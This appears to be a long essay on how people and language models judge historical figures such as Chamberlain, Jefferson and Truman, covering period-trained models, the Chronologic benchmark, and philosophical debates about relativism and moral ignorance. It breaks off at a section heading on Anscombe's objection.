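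Telling the model to answer as someone from the period may not remove any of this. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) compares the result to costume drama, in which characters wear period dress but have modern opinions. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that a period role does not reliably keep out later knowledge. Both papers favour historically bounded models, which are language models trained only on texts written before a chosen date. Such a model has no information about later events, so it doesn't have to ignore them.

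### Models trained only on old texts

TimeCapsule is a small model that Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, most of them British. It predicted Victorian prose much better than GPT-2, an early model trained on modern text. A larger modern model, Mistral-7B, did better still, so a model can predict Victorian prose well even if its training data includes later writing.

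The researchers also gave TimeCapsule words for things that did not exist in 1875, and it continued "computer" with a description of a diseased lung. They suggest that the model linked computing to statistics, then to statistics of death, and then to lungs, which would reveal how Victorian ideas were connected. This is hard to believe without more evidence, because about 7% of the training documents were medical, and a small model given an unfamiliar word may simply produce a common kind of text. Their finding about "progress" is more useful. In TimeCapsule the word lies close to "empire", "dominion" and "conquest", whereas in a modern model it lies close to "improvement" and "invention". A reader could learn something from that about how conquest looked to the people who defended it.

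Two literary scholars tried to distinguish ten passages written by TimeCapsule from ten genuine ones. One spotted every machine-written passage and the other missed 40%, but between them they also mistook 45% of the genuine passages for machine writing. One rejected a passage of Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like the 1990s. So even specialists can be poor judges of whether a text belongs to its period, and a chatbot's user will usually do no better.

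Underwood and colleagues built a larger test, Chronologic, to find out how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930. It has 866 questions from 187 English-language texts. Some ask the model to fill in a missing phrase or sentence, and others test facts and reasoning as people of the time understood them. The hardest ask it to write a passage or a line of dialogue that fits a particular setting. One question asks how important the British politician Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model must answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, before Macaulay. A British government commission had credited Macaulay in 1882, and an answer like the commission's would score badly even though it also dates from the period the test covers.

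Training on period texts did better on one measure, and prompting did better on the other. The first measure compared the probability each model assigned to authentic answers with the probability it assigned to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1930, came first. The fairest comparison is with its twin, which has the same design and size but was trained on the modern web. On the writing tasks, Talkie-1930 preferred the authentic answer 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the twin. Since the two models differ mainly in their training data, the period texts must have helped.

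When the models had to write their own answers, large modern models that were simply told the date and setting scored much higher than the others. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
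| GPT-5.4, given the wrong settings | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

GPT-5.4 did worse when the researchers mixed up the dates and settings, which shows that it was using them rather than writing generic old-fashioned prose. On writing in context, genuine period answers average 90 by design, so a score of 71.7 is still clearly lower. The modern models tended to caricature, putting "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them and making women exaggeratedly pious. A model that exaggerates piety in dialogue might also exaggerate how much a person's religion explains her actions.

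Chronologic measures whether an answer fits its period and has no questions that call for moral judgment. The questions most relevant to hindsight are the 62 that a model should decline because the answer was not known at the time. They belong to the knowledge group of 234 questions, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1, so it can't have failed many of these 62. This suggests that a strong modern model can often tell what people did not yet know, even though it knows the answer. But leaving a fact out of a reply is easier than preventing it from influencing an estimate of risk.

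### What happened when people talked to a period model

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie-1930 to change how living people see the past. In a preregistered experiment, whose plan they published before collecting data, they randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to talk to either Talkie-1930 or GPT-5.5. The participants predicted how their model would complete moral statements, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household. Before and after this task, the participants rated how much people today and people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

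At first, both groups rated people of the past more highly than people of the present. After talking to Talkie-1930, participants lowered their rating of people of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, and the gap between past and present disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 group, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The gap changed by 0.79 points more in the Talkie group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15).

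The participants also knew which kind of model they were using, and the two models differed in size and style as well as in training text. Yakura and colleagues therefore attribute the result to the whole experience rather than to the 1930 cutoff alone. They measured the result within minutes, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that hearing from the past makes people fairer to it. Participants mostly asked Talkie-1930 about subjects such as women's rights, race and homosexuality, where views in 1930 differed most from today's. They may have concluded from its answers that people then cared less about kindness. Someone could judge the past more harshly after such a conversation without understanding any particular decision better. The experiment doesn't show that the lower rating was more accurate, or that Talkie-1930 can judge anyone well.

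### Whether a judge needs both viewpoints

A historically bounded model is also limited as a guide to what someone thought, because its texts come mostly from people who could write and get published. In TimeCapsule's training data, "he", "him" and "his" appear five times as often as the feminine pronouns, and parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of the text. India appears often, but largely as a place for the British to govern, trade with or convert. Underwood and colleagues searched deliberately for other voices, including the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and still say that their test reflects mainly elite experience. This could be a serious problem for judging Jefferson, because what he could have known includes what the people he enslaved said about their lives.

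Even for the powerful, what people published is not the same as what they thought. Underwood and colleagues note that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian warn that TimeCapsule is no "proxy for Victorian consciousness". In the case of Munich, a model trained on everything published by September 1938 would have Chamberlain's speeches, but not his letters to his sister or the minutes of his cabinet, which the public could read only much later. It would lack hindsight, but it would also have less evidence of what he believed than a modern model does. Its training data would include Churchill's view too, so its answers might not represent either man's thinking.

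A cutoff date therefore removes evidence that a judge needs. To reconstruct Chamberlain's decision, the judge should set aside what happened after September 1938 but use any evidence about that month, even if it came to light in 1970. To do this, the judge must know the later history and be able to tell which parts of it Chamberlain could have known.

A model that cannot know the present also cannot judge the past from today's standpoint. If asked whether a colonial conquest was wrong, TimeCapsule could only combine what writers had said by 1875. Some of them condemned conquest, as Theodore Parker did when he attacked Prescott, so its answer might not defend it. But the model could not compare those arguments with anything people have learned or argued since. Whether today's standards should govern the verdict is a separate question, but no one can answer it without knowing both today's standards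 and those of the period.

All this supports Collingwood's view that the historian follows the past thought while keeping her own. Some evidence suggests that modern models can do part of this. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own failed answers next to authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from encouraging this kind of self-criticism rather than from restricting models' knowledge.

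In the case of Munich, a model would first set out what Chamberlain had been told by September 1938, including the bombing forecasts and the warnings he discounted, and use it to estimate how likely Hitler was to break his word. It would consider the occupation of Prague only after that, and would have to explain any change in its estimate. If it called the occupation obvious in advance, a user could ask who had predicted it and when. The model could reasonably cite Churchill's speech in reply, but not the fact that Hitler did invade.

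## Choosing the moral standard and deciding on blame

Two people can agree about what someone knew and intended and still disagree about whether he did wrong, because they judge him by different standards. This matters little for Munich, because Chamberlain and his critics all thought that war was terrible and differed mainly about what Hitler would do next. Jefferson is a harder case. He held more than 600 people as slaves over his lifetime. He freed two of them while he was alive and five more in his will, and after he died his family sold about 130 others to pay his debts. People who accept all of this still argue about whether to judge him by our standards or by those of Virginia in 1790, and about whether he was to blame.

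### What Jefferson wrote and what others told him

Jefferson condemned slavery in writing for most of his adult life. His draft of the Declaration of Independence accused George III of waging "cruel war against human nature itself" through the slave trade, a passage that Congress cut. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, which he wrote in the 1780s, he described the master's power over the slave as despotism and added, "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just." In an 1820 letter he compared slavery to holding a wolf by the ear and wrote, "Justice is in one scale, and self-preservation in the other."

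Jefferson also had a view about why earlier people had missed such wrongs. According to Liberty Matters' *The Historian's Questions*, an essay on Jefferson and slavery, he wrote it in the margin of a book on morality that he read at college. He noted that ancient "savage" nations had killed their prisoners of war, and that the Greeks later enslaved them instead. In his own time the victors only held prisoners for ransom, and he expected the next advance to end ransoms too. He called this progress an "improvement in the moral sense". He thought the prisoners had always had the same rights, and that societies had slowly learned to recognize those rights.

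Benjamin Banneker, a free Black astronomer, challenged Jefferson over slavery in a 1791 letter that quoted the Declaration of Independence back to him. In the same year Robert Carter, another Virginia planter, began freeing more than 450 people. In 1814 Jefferson's young neighbour Edward Coles asked him to lead a campaign for emancipation. Jefferson replied that this was work for the young, and urged Coles to stay in Virginia and look after the people he owned. Coles freed them in 1819 while moving to Illinois.

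Jefferson's defenders can point to real obstacles. His creditors had a claim on the people he owned, and after 1806 anyone he freed normally had to leave the state. He also suspected that Black people were inferior in reason, and he doubted that the two races could live together in freedom.

### Present, past and timeless standards

By present standards, Jefferson's slaveholding was wrong, because nearly everyone today thinks that owning people is wrong. Whether to blame him is a separate question, and the usual complaint, that it is unfair to judge a man who could not have known what we know, applies only to blame. Bierson (2020), in *Judgment, Condemnation, and Historical Context*, gives the example of seventeenth-century surgeons who amputated with unsterilised instruments. We can say that they harmed their patients without condemning them for not knowing about germs.

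A better objection is that a standard gains no authority from being recent. If people in 2226 condemned something that nearly all of us do, we would want reasons other than the date. Most people who judge Jefferson by today's standards would probably say, if pressed, that slavery was just as wrong in 1790 and that we now see this more clearly. They would then be appealing to a standard they think was valid all along.

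Many people would rather judge him by the standards of his own society. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called the crudest version of this view "vulgar relativism". Vulgar relativists argue that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and that it is therefore wrong to judge other societies. Williams pointed out that this argument contradicts itself, because the "wrong" in its conclusion is meant to apply to everybody. A more careful relativist claims only that slaveholding was right for the Virginians and is wrong for us.

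But it is hard to say what the Virginians' standard was. About two in five people in Virginia in 1790 were enslaved, and their opinion of slavery presumably counts as part of what the society thought. Quakers condemned slavery, and the state's own Declaration of Rights said that all men were by nature equally free. Jefferson met the standard if it is what planters did, but not if it is what Virginia publicly professed. The position also has the awkward implication that a lone abolitionist in a slaveholding society would be mistaken about slavery until enough people agreed with him, and would then become right without having changed his mind.

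Jefferson believed in moral standards that are valid at all times. If people have a natural right to liberty, slavery was as wrong in ancient Greece as in Virginia, whatever the Greeks thought. But it is hard to know which of our convictions have this status. Immanuel Kant believed that the moral law binds every rational being, and he also thought masturbation was a worse offence than suicide. Arpaly's *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"* mentions this as a belief that nearly everyone once shared and that led to cruelty to children. Kant's example should make us careful about which standards we call timeless, but it gives us little reason to doubt that slavery was wrong, because the case against slavery rests on what it did to people and does not depend on how confident anyone is.

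### Williams's relativism of distance

Williams did not think we need to judge everyone. "Must I think of myself as visiting in judgement all the reaches of history?" he asked, and made fun of the idea of Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices. His relativism of distance holds only that words like "right" and "wrong" are out of place when a past society is remote enough from ours. It does not claim, as an ordinary relativist would, that the samurai's values were right for the samurai.

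Williams measured a society's remoteness by whether we could adopt its outlook. He called our confrontation with an outlook "real" if a group of us could convert to it and live by it in our actual circumstances. They would have to keep their hold on reality, avoid extensive self-deception, and be able to make sense of their decision afterwards. Otherwise the confrontation is "notional", and he considered moral appraisal inappropriate. He allowed that the difference between the two is a matter of degree. His examples of notional confrontation were the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai, which nobody can now live.

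He restricted this to the past. He thought modern societies are in contact and have to decide how to deal with one another, so all confrontations between living cultures are real. He also made an exception for justice. We may call an ancient society unjust, partly because our own ideas of justice grew out of older ones, and partly because we can do so without asking whether anyone was to blame.

In *The Relativism of Blame and Williams’ Relativism of Distance*, Miranda Fricker (2010) objects that this test draws the line in the wrong place. Williams wanted to rule out judging samurai but not Victorians. Yet a group of people today could not sincerely live as Victorians either, denying women the vote and hiding their ankles for shame, or "not without being a bunch of cranks". Fricker also doubts that a group of Western liberals could reproduce the moral outlook of a Yemeni village at home,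 so by Williams's test our confrontation with that village is notional. Williams would then have to give up judging some of his own contemporaries, which he did not want to do.

She also raises a deeper objection by asking why the possibility of conversion should matter at all. Whether a group could revive an old way of life depends on practical facts, such as how many people would join and what room their society would leave them. These facts don't seem to bear on whether that way of life was cruel. Williams himself said that people who do not practise human sacrifice can recognise it in another culture as the deliberate killing of a captive, and object to it for that reason. Fricker sees no reason why they could not recognise it equally well in a culture that died out long ago.

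The blog post *Can We Morally Judge the Past?* (2020) sets out similar criticisms by the political theorist George Crowder. One answers the objection that judging the remote past is pointless because we cannot influence the dead. People who say "never again" about the Holocaust are blaming the Nazis and also instructing themselves. This answer is weaker for the Bronze Age, although religious traditions carry some moral ideas across thousands of years.

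*Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment* (Gray, 2024) defends Williams against Fricker's criticisms. It argues that a new interpretation of what Williams meant by an "outlook" can let us assess other contemporary societies and the recent past while staying silent about the remote past. Whether we may judge Jefferson, for example, can depend on what his outlook includes. If it includes the whole life of a slaveholding planter, nobody today could sincerely adopt it, and Williams's test would forbid us to judge a man who lived only two centuries ago. If it is the belief in natural rights that he put into the Declaration, millions of people hold it now, so the test would let us judge him. A better account of outlooks might well separate the societies we may judge from those we may not where Williams wanted, but it is harder to see how it could explain why being able to convert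 to an outlook should give us permission to judge it.

Williams's view does little to help Jefferson's defenders. Even if Virginia's planters were as remote from us as the samurai, we could still call their society unjust under his exception for justice.

### Fricker's relativism of blame

Fricker suspects that Williams was uneasy about blame and mistook this for a reason against all moral appraisal. In one late paper he wrote that it would be foolish to think everyone in the past who was not a liberal was "bad, or stupid". She agrees, but we can say that people in the past acted wrongly without thinking they were bad or stupid.

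She proposes leaving judgments of right and wrong as they are and making only blame relative to the period. An agent's blame, she argues, should be judged only against the moral thinking that was routine in his own day. She imagines a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who regularly caned boys. He was not a sadist or a hypocrite, and like almost everyone around him he sincerely thought caning was good discipline. What he did was bad because it was violence against children, but blaming him would be inappropriate because he lacked the means, in his time and place, to see this.

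The excuse has to come from the person's historical or cultural position. A brutal schoolmaster today has no such excuse, even if he cannot see why caning is wrong, because the people around him understand why it is. Henry VIII had no such excuse either when he put Anne Boleyn to death, because the Tudors commonly accepted that a man shouldn't kill his wife for disappointing him.

The excuse also fails for people with more moral insight than their contemporaries. If a schoolmaster of the period had realised that caning was brutal and kept doing it, Fricker would judge him by what he knew. "Exceptional moral insight places an exceptional moral burden," she writes. He might deserve only a little blame if stopping could have lost him his job, but he would still be blameworthy, unlike his more brutal-minded colleagues.

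Jefferson was in almost exactly this position. He had the insight and published it but kept his slaves, so Fricker's principle lets us blame him. His debts and the law of 1806 could reduce the blame, as the risk of dismissal does for the schoolmaster. But they can't have the same weight for every year of his life, because from 1782 Virginia allowed owners to free slaves without asking the government, and until 1806 the people they freed could stay in the state.

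A slaveholder who agonised over slavery, as Jefferson did, deserves more blame than a neighbour who never thought about it. Some readers may find this perverse, but we judge the same way in ordinary life. A man who drives home drunk after explaining to his friends why nobody should drive drunk has less excuse than one who has never heard that it is dangerous. The neighbour's act was still as wrong as Jefferson's, and the people the neighbour enslaved suffered as much.

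For cases in between, Fricker proposes a milder judgment, moral-epistemic disappointment. It suits people who held on to the routine view while a better one was becoming available. Suppose the schoolmaster keeps caning complacently for a few more years, while more and more people say that it is cruel. We can't yet blame him, she thinks, but we can be disappointed in his lack of moral imagination, and he may come to feel the same about himself in retirement. An ordinary Virginia planter in 1790 who had heard and dismissed the Quakers' arguments might deserve this disappointment. Fricker admits that nobody can say exactly how many dissenters it takes to make a thought available, or routine. Answering that for 1790 would require knowing a good deal of history, including who read antislavery pamphlets and who had neighbours like Robert Carter.

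### Rosen's argument that moral ignorance excuses

Gideon Rosen, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks that moral ignorance excuses far more people than Fricker allows. Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, sets out his argument before attacking it. It begins with Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee in the belief that it is sugar. If her mistake was not her fault, she is not to blame for poisoning him. Rosen generalises from cases like this:

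1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
2. He is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from a failure to take reasonable care over his beliefs, for instance by not asking an obvious question. We do not choose our beliefs directly, so we can only be at fault for how we manage them.
3. He may not have realised that he ought to ask the question. In that case he is to blame for not asking only if he is to blame for not realising this, which depends on some still earlier failure.
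4. Blame can therefore only start from an act that someone did while fully aware that he should do something else.

Philosophers call such an act clear-eyed akrasia, from a Greek word for weakness of will. Nobody is to blame for a wrong act unless that act, or an earlier one that led to it, was akratic in this way.

None of the four steps specifies what the person is ignorant of. *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen, 2003) applies the principle to moral ignorance as well as factual ignorance. Rosen's notes for an earlier talk, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999), describe a Sumerian lord who buys and sells captives and separates families when it suits him. Everyone in the ancient Near East thought being a slave was bad luck, but it never occurred to anyone to object to slavery on principle. Rosen says it would have taken "a moral genius" to see that it was wrong. The lord could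 perhaps have worked this out by reasoning, but nobody blames mathematicians before the 1990s for failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, even though they could in principle have done so.

Rosen also considers much more recent people. He would excuse an American father in 1952 who pays for his sons but not his daughters to go to college because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is normal. He would also excuse Truman if bombing Hiroshima was wrong but Truman ordered it after reviewing the moral considerations as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect. Fricker disagrees about Truman. She holds that someone who thinks as hard as he can and still reaches a bad moral judgment is to blame for acting on it, unless his time and place prevented him from doing better.

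Rosen remarks in passing that the Sumerian lord "is not Thomas Jefferson", who was plainly confronted with the case against slavery. The remark suggests that Jefferson was to blame, but Rosen's theory might still excuse him, because it counts as ignorance knowing that an act is wrong but giving the wrong too little weight. Rosen's example is a woman who steals a cab from a parent with two children in the rain. She knows that she has no right to it, but thinks that other people's rights do not matter much. Rosen is inclined to excuse her if this mistake was not her fault.

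We can read Jefferson's remark about justice and self-preservation in the same way. Perhaps he knew that slavery was unjust but sincerely believed that the safety of white Virginians, or his own solvency, mattered more. On Rosen's account, that would make him ignorant of how much the injustice mattered, and we would have to ask whether the ignorance was his fault. If he thought that justice mattered more but kept his slaves because he liked his wine and his house, he was weak-willed and plainly to blame. We can't be sure which it was, and Jefferson may not have been sure himself. The theory implies that a slaveholder could become less blameworthy by caring less about the injustice, which I would count against it.

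### Harman's reply

Harman first narrows the lesson of the cyanide case, that ignorance can excuse. Suppose Alice thinks the white powder is as likely to be cyanide as sugar, and spoons it into Bob's coffee anyway. She doesn't know what the powder is, but nobody would excuse her. So ignorance alone doesn't excuse someone, though a false belief might. This matters for historical figures because many of them had doubts about what they were doing. A planter who thought slavery might well be wrong was uncertain, as Alice was, so his ignorance alone wouldn't excuse him.

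Harman also argues that even a firm and carefully considered moral belief does not excuse someone who acts on it. She thinks we are morally obliged to believe the moral truths that bear on our actions. To explain why, she draws on Arpaly's idea that people are to blame when they act from caring too little about what matters morally. Anne may care about Bill as much as she should, since she was wrong only about the powder. But the Sumerian lord knows that he is taking a child from its mother. If he thinks this is acceptable, Harman would say that the belief is itself a way of caring too little about them. She accepts that he was unlucky to be born where he would turn out like this, but she still thinks he is to blame.

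Harman allows that people can form bad moral views without being lazy or careless. She describes a businessman who worries about his ruthless practices, argues them through with a critical brother, and concludes that they are good for the economy. He has thought about it as responsibly as anyone could ask. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that moral ignorance often comes from the exercise of a vice and that this makes people blameworthy however widespread the ignorance is.

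Arpaly agrees that even honest moral ignorance does not excuse wrongdoing, and supports this with Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is stealing from Jim's owner. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though his moral theory is wrong. If a false moral belief does not cancel credit for a good act, we have reason to doubt that it cancels blame for a bad one.

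The two sides disagree about what we blame people for. Rosen's conclusion is hard to avoid if we blame people for choosing what they know to be wrong, and Harman's is hard to avoid if we blame them for treating others as though they did not count. Her view accounts better for committed Nazis, many of whom thought they were doing right, yet hardly anyone wants to excuse them. It accounts less well for the child soldiers Bierson mentions. They may care very little about their victims, but most of us would hesitate to blame people whose captors had trained them not to care.

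Harman agrees that an innocent factual mistake can excuse, so false beliefs about facts need separate treatment. Slaveholders often said that the people they enslaved were less intelligent or felt less pain. Arpaly suggests asking whether such a belief would justify the act if it were true, and whether the person held it honestly. Jefferson's suspicion that Black people were inferior in reason does badly on both questions. He told the French priest Henri Grégoire in 1809 that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights", so by his own account the suspicion could not justify slavery. When Banneker sent him an almanac full of astronomical calculations, Jefferson praised it to him but later told a friend that Banneker had a very ordinary mind.

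### Moody-Adams on affected ignorance

That episode looks like what the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams calls affected ignorance. Benson's *Culture and Responsibility* quotes her definition of it as "a choice not to know something that is morally important" and that would otherwise be easy to know. Moody-Adams points out that people who gain from a practice have good reason not to look at it closely. The free men and women of ancient Greece lived off the work of slaves, so they may have avoided thinking about what was wrong with slavery, and we should not assume that their culture made them unable to see it.

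She also objects to blaming a culture for what its members do. A culture continues only because individuals carry it on, and each of them chooses how. If we attribute the planters' character to Virginia's culture, we forget that they made that culture, and we give ourselves a more comfortable view of our ancestors.

Benson thinks Moody-Adams is right about many cases but wrong to extend the point to all of them. Aristotle gained from slavery, but he examined the arguments about it and still concluded that some slavery was natural. As an aristocrat he had little chance to find out what enslaved people could do, because slavery itself hid the evidence from him. A man born into slavery who half accepted it is a harder case for Moody-Adams. He would have gained little practical benefit from working out whether slavery was just, and he had few ways to see it as something people had made and could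 change, so it would be absurd to accuse him of choosing not to know.

Benson concludes that we should ask less about what people were able to know and more about what we could fairly expect of them. This seems the more useful question, partly because historians can help answer it. They can find out whether someone had heard the arguments, whether he profited from ignoring them, and how much contact he had with the people he was wronging. Jefferson had heard the arguments against slavery, made some of them himself, and lived among the people he enslaved, so ignorance, whether real or affected, does little to explain his conduct.

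The table shows how these views apply to three slaveholders. The planter is an imaginary neighbour of Jefferson's who had heard of Quakers but never doubted that slavery was acceptable. The entries for him are inferences from each view.

| View | Sumerian lord | Unquestioning planter, 1790 | Jefferson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame depends on the routine moral thinking of the time (Fricker) | Not to blame | Probably not to blame, but disappointing | To blame, because he saw further |
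| Blame must start from knowing wrongdoing (Rosen) | Not to blame | To blame only if he knowingly avoided the question | To blame, unless he innocently misjudged how much the wrong mattered |
| Caring too little is enough for blame (Harman) | To blame | To blame | To blame |
| Choosing not to know is no excuse (Moody-Adams) | To blame if he chose not to know | Probably to blame | To blame, since he did know |

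All four views support blaming Jefferson, with one reservation in Rosen's case. Much of the public argument about him therefore concerns an excuse he cannot use, that he was "a man of his time". It is a much better defence of an ordinary planter of his day.

Another common reason for going easy on Jefferson is that most of us would have done the same. Bierson accepts that we probably would have, but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. It would be hypocritical to look down on slaveholders if we would have kept slaves ourselves, but that doesn't make them any better than we thought, and it may mean that we are worse.

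### What the choice demands of a machine

A language model asked whether Jefferson was to blame can take a side in this dispute and give its reasons, or it can give a conditional verdict, which states what follows on each view. If it says only that Jefferson was a man of his time, it takes a side without telling the user.

Taking a side commits the model to treating similar cases alike. If it excuses the planter because everyone around him accepted slavery, it should excuse the father of 1952 on the same grounds or explain how the cases differ. Most Germans who became Nazis, for example, had grown up with other moral teachings and had heard their new beliefs challenged, as Arpaly notes, so they have a weaker claim to honest ignorance than the Sumerian lord. A model that excuses one slaveholder and condemns another but can't give a reason is probably following the tone of what people have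 written about each man.

A conditional verdict might be that Jefferson's slaveholding was wrong, that he was to blame because he knew it was wrong, and that his unquestioning neighbour was to blame only if moral ignorance is no excuse. This is more honest than false confidence about the neighbour. But it would be evasive to answer "it depends on your ethical framework" about Jefferson too, because the main views of blame mostly agree about him.

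Under either approach, the model has to know what Jefferson had read, written and heard, and when. It must also distinguish a false belief about facts from a false belief about morality, and doubt from settled conviction. Someone might say "he did not know it was wrong" about a Sumerian who had never heard an objection, a planter who preferred not to listen, or a man who knew it was wrong but said otherwise in public, and each deserves a different judgment.

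### What models say about standards and blame

The software vendor Opper has published informal "roundtables" in which several models vote on a question and discuss it. In *Do you think that historical figures should be judged primarily within the...*, all six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose "somewhat agree" when asked about judging people in the context of their time. The same six all chose "somewhat disagree" about using modern ethical standards in *Do you think that historical figures should be judged primarily by modern...*.

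This is a vendor's small sample, with one published result for each question, and the votes were not independent. Gemini first chose "fully disagree" on modern standards and changed its vote after reading the other models' answers. The unanimity is weak evidence that models share a considered view. It may only show that they tend to choose the moderate option on a scale, especially when they can see that others chose it.

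The models' reasons are more informative than their votes. GPT-5.4 wrote that context "explains behavior; it does not fully excuse it", and several others mentioned that slavery had opponents at the time, which is close to Fricker's question about which moral thoughts were available. But the models mostly treated "judging" people as a single act. They seldom specified whether context affects the wrongness of an act or only the blame for it, and the answer to Opper's questions depends on that distinction.

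In the first discussion, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote that Jefferson lived when abolitionism was "nascent", which made outright modern condemnation "simplistic". In the second, it called his slaveholding wrong and open to modern criticism. The two statements are compatible if the first is about blame and the second is about the act, but Grok did not make that distinction. It also left out Jefferson's own condemnations of slavery, which are the best evidence against excusing him. Sonar Pro did better by citing a philosopher's argument that Jefferson understood the wrong he was doing, and treating this as a reason to hold him accountable.

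Some of the models also stated disputed claims as if they were settled. Sonar Pro wrote that ignorance can partly excuse people, "much like excusing outdated medical practices", but Harman rejects this comparison between moral and factual ignorance. Kimi K2.5 wrote that people could have known slavery was wrong "even in ancient times". It may be right, but it gave no argument. Bierson attributes a similar view to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought that human reason makes the main outlines of morality available to everyone. Rosen offers his Sumerian lord as a counterexample to this view.

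A model's answers about standards in general may not match how it treats ignorance in a particular case. The experiment with the strawberry farmer and the flood, in which older models blamed her more after a bad outcome, comes closer to testing this. But the farmer knew that workers' lives mattered and was ignorant only about the river, so the result doesn't show how those models would treat someone who had never learned that a practice was wrong.

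A fairer test would change only what the person knew, keeping the act and its consequences the same. A model could judge three planters who each separate a family by selling a child. The first has never heard anyone object to slavery, the second has heard objections and refuses to discuss them, and the third has written a pamphlet calling slavery a crime. A model that follows Fricker should call all three sales equally wrong and blame the third planter most. One that follows Harman could blame all three, and should not excuse the first. A model that called the first planter's sale less wrong would be confusing how wrong the act was with how much he is to blame. The test should also include a planter who mistakenly believes he is sending the child to live with relatives. On every view discussed here, such an honest mistake might reduce his blame for separating the family, but not for holding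 its members as slaves.

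## Weighing the considerations and reaching a verdict

A judge may know what someone did, understand how the decision looked to that person and settle on a moral standard, and still find that the considerations conflict. President Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb is a well-known example. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan decided to surrender the next day. By the end of the year the two bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians. Truman's defenders say the bombs prevented an invasion that would have killed far more. His critics say he could have avoided an invasion without the bombs, or that killing so many civilians would have been wrong even if there was no other way to avoid one.

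### Stimson's defence

Truman's Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, published the official defence, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947), in Harper's Magazine. He wrote that Japan still had about five million men under arms in July 1945 and showed no sign of accepting unconditional surrender. American forces planned to blockade and bomb the country until November, then invade the southern island of Kyushu, and the main island of Honshu the following spring. Stimson understood that the campaign might cause "over a million casualties, to American forces alone", and he expected Japanese losses to be much larger. He believed that only a "tremendous shock" would make the Emperor and his military advisers give in, and that such a shock would save many times more lives than it took, Japanese as well as American.

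Stimson also explained why officials had turned down gentler ways of using the bomb. The Interim Committee, which he chaired and which advised on atomic policy, considered giving Japan a detailed warning or exploding a bomb over uninhabited land. Its members worried that the bomb might fail, because even a successful test in New Mexico would not prove that it would explode at the right height when dropped from an aircraft. A dud after a public warning would have encouraged Japan to fight on, and there were few bombs to spare. Four physicists advising the committee, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", although some of their colleagues favoured a demonstration. One committee member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, first agreed to an attack without warning and then changed his mind.

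The United States could also have waited, relying on the blockade, conventional bombing and the Soviet Union, which declared war on Japan on 8 August. Or it could have offered Japan better terms by promising that the Emperor could stay. Stimson himself suggested something like this in a memorandum of 2 July, but the Allies left it out of the Potsdam Declaration, their final demand for surrender. Stimson knew that Japan had asked the Soviet government to help negotiate a peace, but he dismissed those proposals because they would have let Japan keep important conquered territory. He concluded that bombing the two cities was "our least abhorrent choice".

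Stimson's article is good evidence of the government's case, but not a neutral record. History News Network reports that the Truman administration commissioned it to answer critics, that the young McGeorge Bundy wrote most of it, and that General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, helped edit it. *Four Days in May*, a study of Stimson's part in the decision, questions his later claim that the only choice was between the bomb and a costly invasion. Newspapers, textbooks and politicians have repeated that claim for decades, so a language model could easily state it as fact.

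### The disputed casualty estimates

Historians also dispute Stimson's figure of a million casualties, which would include the wounded and missing as well as the dead. In June 1945 military planners estimated that invading southern Kyushu and then the plain around Tokyo would cause about 193,500 American casualties, including 40,000 dead. A study for the War Department in July estimated between 1.7 and 4 million casualties, including 400,000 to 800,000 dead. The June planners expected fewer Japanese troops on Kyushu than were there by August, so their figure was probably too low. Truman wrote in his memoirs that an invasion might have killed half a million Americans.

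These numbers matter because Stimson's argument compares deaths from the bombs with deaths from an invasion. Suppose the bombs killed 150,000 people and an invasion would have killed 500,000 on all sides. Bombing then kills fewer people on average if the chance of an invasion without it was above 30%. If an invasion would have killed only 200,000, that chance has to be above 75%. This calculation is too simple. It leaves out people who would have died from the blockade, conventional bombing and Japanese occupation while the war went on, and counting them would help Stimson's case. It also leaves out the possibility that an offer about the Emperor might have ended the war sooner, which would weaken his case.

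The U.S. government's own Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 without either the bombs or an invasion. Some historians reject that conclusion. The survey matters to whether the bombs were necessary, but less to whether Truman was to blame, since he could not have read it in 1945.

### Anscombe's objection

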